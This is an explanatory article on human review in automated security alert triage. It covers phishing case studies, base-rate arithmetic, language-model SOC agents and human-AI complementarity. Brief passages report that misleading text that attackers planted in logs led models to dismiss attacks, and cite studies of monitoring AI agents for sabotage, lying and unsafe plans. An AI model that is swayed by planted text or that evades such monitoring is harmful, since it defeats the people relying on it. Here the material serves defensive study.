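# Human review in automated threat detection and response: what it adds, what it costs and how it is organised

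## What is human-in-the-loop review?

In human-in-the-loop review, an automated system flags possible threats and a person judges each flag before anyone acts on it. Email filters, bank fraud monitors, weapon scanners and the safety classifiers that run over chatbot conversations all score events and flag those that score high enough. Organisations add human review because many flags are wrong, and acting on a wrong one can lock an innocent person out of an account or bring police to their door. People also use the term more loosely for systems that act on their own while someone monitors them or is available to investigate complaints.

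A detector is any automated system that does this scoring. The flag it raises is an alert, and the person who judges the alert is a reviewer. Many companies have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computer systems for attacks. Reviewers in a SOC are called analysts.

### From event to response

Suppose an accounts clerk at a large company receives an email that looks like a payroll notice. Its link leads to a copy of the company's login page, and anyone who types a password there gives it to a criminal. This kind of deception is called phishing.

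The arrival of the email is an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's guide to handling attacks, uses that word for any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including a login attempt or a software update. The company's mail filter is the first detector to score the email. Companies often tune such filters to be permissive to avoid blocking genuine mail, and this email scores just low enough to get through. The clerk notices an odd sender address and presses a button to report it.

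*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how one company handled emails that employees reported as suspicious. The study ran for 15 months in 2019 and 2020 at a logistics, finance and transport firm with more than 56,000 employees, about 21,000 of whom had a reporting button in their email program. Each reported email went first to a second detector, an anti-phishing appliance, which decided the clear cases. IT staff decided the rest.

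If the appliance finds the payroll link suspicious, it raises an alert and an analyst does triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, those to investigate and those to act on at once. Nelson and colleagues describe triage as a quick check that something real has happened and an estimate of how severe and urgent it is. They advise against taking cases in order of arrival. Larger SOCs split the work by seniority. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of analysts who do triage, a second who investigate, and a third who hunt for threats that raised no alert and do forensic work.

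An analyst starts the investigation by asking whether the clerk clicked and who else got the email. The clerk's own account is useful but can be wrong. The reporting button in the study had a tick box for employees who had opened the link or attachment, and 13% of the reports on simulated phishing emails wrongly said that they had, so an analyst will want the network logs. One clerk's report can also lead the analyst to hundreds of copies of the email. Lain and colleagues searched for mail resembling what employees had reported as phishing in the last five months and found 252 large campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails.

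Then someone decides whether this is an attack and what to do about it. The first response is usually to contain the damage by deleting the copies, blocking the fake page, and disabling the clerk's account if she typed in her password. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software do some of this automatically, such as quarantining malicious files, and recommend that staff also be able to choose containment measures manually. Some of these choices are hard to automate. For example, shutting an intruder out quickly gets the business running again, but it also ends any chance to watch what the intruder was after.

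The last step is feedback. The verdict on the payroll email can inform the filter's settings, so that the next copy scores higher. NIST's 2012 guide placed this step in a meeting after the incident, which made sense when incidents were rare and recovery took a day or two. The 2025 guide that replaced it recommends passing lessons on as soon as anyone learns them. The clerk can get feedback too. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more than other reporters did. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the other group included people who had reported only harmless mail, and frequent reporters are more likely to be right at least once.

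Over the 15 months, employees reported 7,191 emails, not counting the researchers' own tests. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Human reviewers decided 689 cases, about one and a half a day, and overturned the appliance's verdict in 50 of them. Without the appliance, they would have had nearly 16 cases a day to decide.

### Counting the mistakes

A few measures describe how well any part of this chain works. Suppose the company's mail filter scores 10,000 emails in a morning, a number invented for illustration.

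| | Phishing | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,800 | 9,820 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A harmless email that raises an alert is a false positive, and the filter produced 100 of them. The 20 phishing emails that raised no alert are false negatives. A real threat is also a false negative if it raises an alert but a reviewer dismisses it. The base rate is the share of all examined emails that are real threats, here 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats, here 80 out of 180, or 44%. Recall is the share of real threats that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100. Because the base rate is so low, false alerts outnumber true ones even though the filter wrongly flags only one in 99 harmless emails.

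The threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alert. With a higher one, the filter might flag only 70 emails, 60 of them phishing. Precision would climb to 86% and recall would fall to 60%. (The word also has a second use, for the standard that a case must meet before someone acts on it.)

An analyst now reviews the original 180 alerts. She correctly dismisses 98 of the 100 harmless ones and mistakenly dismisses 4 of the 80 real ones. The company acts on the remaining 78 emails, of which 76 are phishing. Precision rises from 44% to 97%, while recall falls from 80% to 76%. In general, an analyst who sees only alerts can remove false positives but cannot find what the detector missed, and every real threat she dismisses by mistake adds to the misses. Recall improves only if she looks beyond the alert, as in the search for other copies of the payroll email.

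Some alerts never get a decision from an analyst, and Ndichu and colleagues track the share of these separately. That share grows when alerts exceed review capacity, the number that reviewers can examine in a given time. A real attack among the unreviewed alerts is as bad for the company as one that never raised an alert.

The same measures apply to people who report threats. Of those 7,191 reports, 1,289 were neither harmless mail nor spam, so the employees' precision was about 18% if spam counts as a false positive. Their recall on real attacks is unknown because nobody has a count of the phishing emails that went unreported, but the researchers' simulated phishing emails give an idea of it. Employees who used computers for much of their work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, and those who used a single specialised program reported under 8%. Although individuals failed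 to report most of these emails, Lain and colleagues estimate that a campaign aimed at 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, very probably one of them within five minutes.

### Where the person stands

A person can enter this chain at several points, and each catches different errors.

In the strict sense, human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Suppose a security appliance proposes to delete a payroll email from 300 mailboxes and disable a clerk's account. Nothing happens until an analyst agrees, so the analyst can stop a wrongful action before it affects anyone. The drawback is delay, because the email stays in all 300 mailboxes while the proposal waits for review.

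With a human on the loop, the appliance deletes the email at once, and the analyst watches a running list of its actions and can stop or reverse them. This is faster, and it suits actions that are easy to undo. A payroll notice deleted in error can be restored within the hour, but if the clerk's account is wrongly locked on the afternoon of a tax deadline, unlocking it the next day does not help much. On-the-loop review also depends on someone watching the list, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

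Appeals come later still. Hogan Lovells, a law firm writing on British data protection rules, distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while a decision is being made, from human intervention, a safeguard that applies afterwards. An appeal can correct a particular error if the person affected knows about it. A clerk who cannot log in will call the help desk within minutes, but a supplier whose invoices are quarantined may wonder for weeks why they haven't been paid. Appeals also reveal only false positives, because attackers who get through have no reason to report it.

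To learn about false negatives, someone has to check a sample of what the detector passed as harmless, but false negatives are rare. In the table above, 20 of the 9,820 emails without an alert are phishing, so an analyst who reads 100 of those without an alert at random has less than a one-in-five chance of finding any. Sampling works better for checking alerts, where errors are common, and for spotting drift over weeks. It happens too late to change how the sampled emails were first handled. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single cases, and argue that an organisation needs both, plus a third layer that enforces legal and contractual duties.

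Finally, people write the rules. They choose the threshold, the actions the appliance may take alone, and the criteria for calling something an attack. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), stresses how much of an automated system consists of such choices. A rule that the appliance may never disable an account by itself protects every employee, including those whose cases no analyst will see. But the people who wrote the rule settled it before the payroll email existed, so they cannot notice anything odd about that email.

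### When is the review real?

People are involved at so many points in these systems that almost any system could be described as having a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues define the term as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They add that this person need not be effective, so an analyst who approves every alert without reading it qualifies. They chose a broad definition deliberately because they wanted to survey laws that place people in automated processes without equipping them for the job.

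Under British law, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated, and so triggers special safeguards, if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement*, its report on automated hiring, that a human must be able to really influence the decision before it applies, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Designing the system does not count. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed they had such involvement, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In the report's case study, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but reads the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made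 each one.

The same can happen with an alert queue. If an analyst opens the alerts that the appliance scored highest, then selects all the others and presses "dismiss", the analyst has closed every case but assessed only some of them.

A practical test of human-in-the-loop review, for the payroll email or any other alert, is whether the system waits for the person and whether the person has the information, time and authority to say no.

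The first part is easy to check, but a system can easily appear to meet it without doing so. If the appliance asks for approval but goes ahead after 60 seconds without an answer, it does not wait, and the analyst is at best on the loop rather than in it.

An analyst who sees only a score and a button doesn't have enough information to disagree with the appliance. They also need the email itself, the link's true destination and some idea of who else received the email. A screen can show all of this but make it hard to find. Gaube and colleagues list three requirements: the relevant signs must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly.

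Arrangements that look sound on paper fail most obviously when the reviewer has too little time. Crootof and colleagues cite an extreme case from driving. The US road safety regulator found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot software gave up control less than one second before impact, so a human was formally in charge when the car crashed. In an office, the time available depends on how many alerts each analyst must close per shift. DLA Piper, another law firm, describes the usual form of the problem, in which a policy document keeps a person in the loop but the real workflow gives that person limited time and information.

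A reviewer's authority depends on both their formal powers and how free they feel to use them. Colorado's law on government use of facial recognition defines meaningful human review as review by someone with training and the power to alter the decision. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight* (2025), a summary of advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. For example, an analyst may be authorised either to let a security appliance disable a finance director's account or to stop it, but know that letting it proceed will bring an angry phone call.

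Few organisations have the resources to pass this test for every alert, and they do not need to. In a checklist on human oversight, EDPS (2026) asks for formal and robust oversight where an automated decision puts people at high risk and accepts lighter methods elsewhere. It is reasonable to let the appliance delete obvious spam unsupervised, but disabling an account should require approval from a person who can refuse.

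An organisation can count how often its reviewers reject the machine's verdicts. The IT staff in the phishing study overturned 7% of the verdicts that reached them, so they evidently could reject one. A record with no rejections would be harder to interpret. It could equally result from a perfect detector or from a reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little checking. To tell the two apart, someone has to slip in cases with known answers, much as the researchers did when they sent employees their own phishing emails.

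## Why do good detectors raise mostly false alarms?

The mail filter in the last section raised more false alerts than true ones, even though its task was fairly easy because one email in a hundred was phishing. Successful break-ins and serious plans for violence are much rarer among the events that detectors score, and precision falls as the base rate falls.

### The base-rate argument

Precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise an alert. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

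precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all events that are threats and raise an alert. The denominator is the share of all events that raise an alert, whether they are threats or harmless.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. Its 99% recall means it catches 99 of the attacks, but its 1% false positive rate means it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are real attacks, a precision of about 1%. The detector is 99% accurate, yet an analyst would open about a hundred harmless alerts for every attack it detects.

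Catching the last attack would barely change the precision. Lowering the false positive rate raises it much more, as the table shows for a detector whose recall stays at 99%.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its starting value. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would normally reduce recall too, so the table's figures are optimistic. How much precision an organisation needs depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. One real alert in a hundred may be acceptable if checking takes ten seconds, but not if every alert sends police to someone's home.

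*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to computer security. It begins with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

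Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. At one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and precision is 2%, and he expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, so he used research on operators at sites such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. His traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are a tiny share of events.

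Requiring more than one piece of evidence can reduce the share of alerts that are false alarms. In the worked case, the odds that any given event is an attack start at 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 99, which brings them to about 1 to 101. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the event, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds rise another 99-fold, to almost even. In practice, the errors are often related. For example, an unusual overnight backup can trip both detectors.

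*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the benefit of combining signals in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found only 1%. A system that added up weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% with a limit of ten a day. For attacks that crossed several systems, letting suspicion spread between linked accounts and machines raised the share found from 62% to 81% at that limit. But when the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within the limit halved, because many more harmless events could fill the same few places in the queue.

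### What working SOCs see

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users and nine SOC staff. The center's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The researchers sorted the alerts from the last 578 days by cause.

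| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% figure as field evidence that Axelsson's constraint still applies. The figure is a share of alerts, so it measures precision. The base rate among all network events must have been even lower.

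The figure also depends heavily on one break-in and on what counts as a real threat. An intruder got into a database server through an account with no password and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords for over three hours. This produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and the other two successful attacks in the period produced the remaining 13. Without that intruder, the share would have been about one in a million. If a SOC counted failed attempts as real threats, precision would be 27% or more. Alerts on failed attempts correctly indicated an attack, but they seldom needed an analyst's attention.

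Even this many alerts did not catch every attack. Eleven attacks succeeded between 2018 and 2022, and account owners or other people and tools found four of them without the network alerts. Yang and colleagues caution that they studied one SOC with an unusually open network, and that they had no access to alerts from individual computers.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 staff in seven SOCs, most of them British. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alarm. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200. The researchers recruited people through senior contacts, so none of these numbers is an estimate for the industry.

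In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents said that their tools frequently produced false positives, although an earlier interview study had found that SOC staff did not consider them a serious problem. The later study's interviews suggested that this was because much of what people called false positives were benign triggers, alerts that correctly match their rule but have a harmless cause. For instance, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java is right every time it fires, but many companies knowingly keep old versions running because they have older systems.

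Some other false alerts come from rules that are too crude. One SOC's customer sold a piece of furniture with the words "drop table" in its name. Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the rule off without missing real attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier research in which such unspecific rules caused analysts a great deal of needless work. It also cites criticism of machine-learning filters as an "end of pipe" remedy that leaves the rules unchanged.

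A more specific rule might not have flagged the furniture seller. Such rules would help less with benign triggers, because the missing fact is usually about the organisation. At the supercomputing centre, 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside security firms testing its defences by arrangement. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test its blocking system and had not documented.

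### Can language models sort the alerts?

A large language model can do much of a first-tier analyst's work: reading an alert, searching the logs for related activity, and either dismissing the alert or passing it on. Some test results look nearly perfect but include too few harmless alerts to establish a low false positive rate. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts, half of which were real, and 34 of 35 in a second set. It made no mistakes on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but a model that wrongly flags 3% of harmless alerts would have about a one-in-eleven chance of doing the same. Showing that a false positive rate is as low as 0.01% would take tens of thousands of harmless alerts.

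In a larger test, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of which came from an attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts.

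The agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30% when they returned something. Asking an agent to check its own work could make its verdicts less accurate. In one design, this corrected 25 verdicts but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

The researchers then split the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. The second looks for flaws in that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third makes the decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert. With the same model and the same logs, the three agents missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3%. The evidence had been in the logs all along, so most of the earlier misses were failures of reasoning. On a sample of 300 alerts, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as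 well as GPT-4.1.

The new system also passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of about 1.2%. Its precision in the test was 95%, but 18% of the test alerts were real. If it had the same error rates on the 10,098 alerts from the worked case, analysts would receive about 96 real alerts and 117 false ones. That would greatly reduce their workload and raise precision from 1% to 45%. At the supercomputing centre, where only one alert in 10,000 belonged to a successful attack, the same error rates would leave precision below 1%. Language models can therefore raise precision a great deal, but it still depends on the share of alerts that are real.

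A filter can also remove real attacks. In Canale's simulation, language models removed about 90% of the false positives they received, but they also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Results improved when a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model decide only the rest. A complete system of this kind, using Google's Gemini 4, found 61% of the attacks, with about six false positives a day.

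Another option is to let the model answer that it is uncertain. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tested models on simple attacks such as password guessing. Fewer than 1% of the runs on harmless alerts ended in a "malicious" verdict, but some models tended to give uncertain answers. Each uncertain answer leaves work for an analyst, so a low false positive rate alone overstates how much work the model saves.

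Most of the evidence in this field comes from simulations and benchmarks. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset reported results from working security operations centres (SOCs).

### Where better reasoning runs out

Some alerts remain ambiguous however well a model analyses them. Three of the seven attack alerts that the split-role system missed had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. Surrounding activity can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, but Tsegai and colleagues note that some events stay unclear until someone supplies facts about the organisation, such as who holds which role and which maintenance work managers have approved.

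The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed gave several examples of missing context. A surge of strange network traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. Heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company was explained by the customer having just bought that company. A worrying silence one Friday was due to different working hours. A language model with access to change records, calendars and the news could clear up many such cases, probably faster than a person. It could not have looked up the scanner at the supercomputing centre, because nobody had recorded it.

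Intent is harder to establish. An employee who downloads the customer list a week before resigning may be stealing it or finishing a report, and the logs would look the same. Similarly, a novelist and a poisoner can ask a chatbot the same question, and "I'm going to kill him" may only express annoyance at a brother. A keyword rule flags all of these messages. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to recognise a joke or a scene from a story, so models that reason better can reduce part of the problem. But the text may not contain the deciding fact, because someone with a real plan can present it as fiction, and a sincere threat can read like a joke to anyone who does not know the sender.

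Conditions also change after developers have tuned a detector. Axelsson noted that in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were of a kind new to them. The same thing happened a quarter of a century later in Canale's simulation, where the complete system with Gemini 4 found only 17% of attacks whose types had not been used in tuning. A language model at the end of the chain cannot detect an attack that raised no alert at an earlier stage.

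Harmless activity of an unfamiliar kind can also cause false alarms. Canale tested a malware detector that read the raw bytes of files and was almost perfect on familiar software. When harmless programs were built with an unfamiliar set of tools, the detector gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999 out of 1. A different detector, which used features of each file's structure, still worked well on the same programs. Developers can therefore remove some of this weakness through better design, but they have to discover it first.

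Attackers deliberately change their methods to avoid detection. Axelsson expected them to do this once detection rules were on sale and open to inspection. A language model relies less on exact patterns, so small variations should be less useful against it. However, it also reads text that attackers can write, and in Canale's tests, misleading explanations in the logs led models to dismiss more attacks. Training may make models harder to mislead, but attackers will keep looking for methods that still work.

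Finally, some outcomes are never observed. When a system blocks a connection or suspends an account, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. When an analyst dismisses an alert, the investigation ends, and a mistake comes to light only if someone later notices the damage. Yang and colleagues could not establish the cause of 24% of the alerts in their main sample, and these may include successful attacks that the SOC missed. The SOC's automatic blocking system was supposed to act only on high-confidence patterns, but when the researchers reviewed the alert categories with two of its analysts, they found that about 39% of the alerts the system had acted on were benign triggers. A detector trained to treat all those blocks as confirmed attacks would repeat the errors.

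Better reasoning cannot make up for a missing record of which events were attacks. Tsegai et al. and Canale could count the attacks their systems missed because they had a list of every attack in the data. A working SOC has no such list, and it can rarely let a suspected attack run its course just to find out whether the alert was right.

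## What does a human reviewer add?

A human reviewer can often ask for the information needed to settle an alert when the logs do not contain it. People also make different mistakes from machines, may recognise new kinds of attack, supply the verdicts from which detectors learn, and can be held accountable for decisions. The evidence is stronger for some of these contributions than for others, and some do not strictly require a person.

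### Facts from outside the logs

Suppose someone logs in with an accounts clerk's password from a hotel in Lisbon at two in the morning. The logs would look the same whether the clerk was travelling or a thief had her password, so an analyst phones her to find out which. The analyst phones rather than emails because a thief might read the clerk's email but probably does not control her phone.

Knowing the organisation helps in the same way. An analyst who has heard about a planned security test, like those at the supercomputing centre, can close the resulting alerts in seconds.

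Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, recorded how often such knowledge mattered in the SOC of a large university, where analysts tried out an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The assistant marked 40 of 108 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer from elsewhere on the internet. The analysts knew that students ran their own devices and that such tunnels were common there. On 12 alerts, analysts filled in details that the assistant's searches had not found, such as who owned a device. Local knowledge can also mislead analysts, who might dismiss an intruder's tunnel just as quickly.

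### Mistakes that differ from the machine's

A reviewer who has no more information than an AI system can still help by catching its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 real attacks raise alerts, and the AI wrongly dismisses 100 of them. A reviewer who would also misjudge 100 of the 1,000 then rereads every alert the AI dismissed. How many of the missed attacks the reviewer catches depends on how many of them the reviewer would also have missed.

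| Attacks that both judges get wrong | Attacks the second judge rescues | Attacks still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unrelated mistakes) | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |

Each judge catches 90% of attacks in every row, so accuracy alone does not show whether a second judge is worth having. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that hospitals measure how much the two judges' errors overlap before using AI to check diagnoses. Multiplying the two error rates gives the share of cases that both would get wrong if their mistakes were unrelated. The hospital would then compare this with the share that both actually get wrong.

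The actual share is usually higher, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 questions to AI models and to 416 people recruited online. Some of the questions asked whether a chatbot was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. The researchers had chosen tasks that were difficult for AI, so there would be less to gain on easier ones.

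In the same test, people were a more useful complement to a model than a second AI was. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Instructing a model to think differently is not a dependable remedy. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), prompts that asked for contrarian reasoning or a focus on different information did not reliably make a model's forecasting errors less correlated with people's.

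People share textbooks and habits too, so several analysts may all miss the same attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, to be useful, reviewers need to fail on different cases from the system they are checking, but need not be independent of one another.

That difference can disappear once the person and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Seeing the model's answers may also make people less accurate. Shi and colleagues' panels correctly answered 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but only 21% when they could see a shortlist of answers from the model. The researchers did not establish that assignment to the two conditions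 was random, so the shortlist may not explain the whole drop. Still, it is safer for the analyst to reach a verdict before seeing the machine's.

### New threats and new labels

When an attack is too new for a detector to recognise, a person may still notice that it does not fit the way the organisation works, or that it resembles a trick seen elsewhere. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw this when people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked for sabotage by AI agents. People picked up warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. These observations come from particular test cases and do not show how often analysts recognise a truly new attack. Ndichu and colleagues list recognising new threats among analysts' contributions but do not measure it.

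Analysts' verdicts can also improve the detector. Each verdict labels an example as harmless or malicious, and developers can use these labels to train the next version. Labelling alerts one by one is slow, so a system called DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events for an analyst to label together. Ndichu and colleagues report that this cut analysts' workload by about 90% in DeepCASE's evaluation. However, one wrong label then affects a whole group.

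Tired analysts produce worse labels, and even a careful label can be ambiguous. At the university, analysts closed some alerts as benign because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. That was a reasonable way to close a ticket (the record of an alert under investigation), but a detector trained on those labels might learn to classify such traffic as harmless.

### Someone to answer for the decision

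A person who signs a decision can explain it later and may face consequences if they made it carelessly, so they have a reason to check the evidence. The university's analysts filed their reports under their own names. At first the AI assistant described its findings only in text, and the analysts would not rely on it even though the text was correct. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In more than four weeks, they used the assistant on only three tickets.

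The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use grew, and in the last four weeks of the records analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant. The report layout and other things also changed during this time, so the screenshots may not account for all of the increase. The analysts also knew they were using an experimental tool at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if managers formally approved the tool.

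### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

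When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows both effects. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

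The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creating content, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Judging an alert is a decision, the type of task on which combinations did worse. As AI gets better at triage, a person who merely second-guesses it will do harm on more alerts.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear overall loss or gain when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. A later meta-analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and again finds a loss on average. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone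 by 0.35. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

Software that picks between a person's answer and an AI's has shown little or no benefit over relying on one of them alone. In a study by Xu and colleagues with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, it raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to confirm. Across 260 arrangements tested by Shi and colleagues, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The software had to predict when the AI was wrong, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to that.

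These averages are evidence against asking a person to repeat the machine's work on the same material. They are weaker evidence about the analyst who phones the clerk, because a person classifying a picture of a bird can't call anyone for more information. Accuracy scores also don't measure the value of having someone answerable for the decision. Most participants in the tests by Xu, Shi and their colleagues were not doing their own jobs, so a field study is a useful complement.

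### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Two doctoral students on Banstola and colleagues' team worked shifts as entry-level analysts for about 14 months and built the AI assistant around that work. It could search the SOC's records and outside databases but could not change any system or close a ticket. During the last four months, they offered it to the more experienced analysts. The researchers examined 108 tickets from six people, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

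Analysts used some or all of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 final reports. The median similarity between draft and final report was 96.7%, where a report rewritten from scratch would score roughly 50%. Analysts relied less on the assistant's judgement. Their verdict matched the assistant's on 72 tickets, and they deleted its recommended action on 34. The assistant mainly saved them the work of gathering and writing up evidence.

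On seven tickets, the assistant called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Only one was a clear AI error, in which the assistant reported a known piece of malware as being on the computer when the alert had mentioned it only as background. The other six were judgement calls, five of them about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malicious pattern. In a separate case, the assistant invented a web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it had come from.

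Analysts caught errors, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets on which they agreed with the assistant. If an analyst and the assistant both missed an attack, the ticket would count as agreement. Using the assistant was voluntary, so analysts may have chosen tickets they expected it to handle well. The study was also observational, with no comparison group.

The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the assistant, but relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. In an earlier pilot, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed eight tickets both by hand and with the AI, and reported an average saving of about 40%. The total saving was 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but only 4%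 on the four they did with the AI first. They already knew each ticket when they repeated it, which made the second method look faster, so the real saving is probably between these two figures.

Few other studies were conducted in the field. In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies by how close each came to real operations.

| Type of evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Working SOCs or real SOC alerts | 9 |
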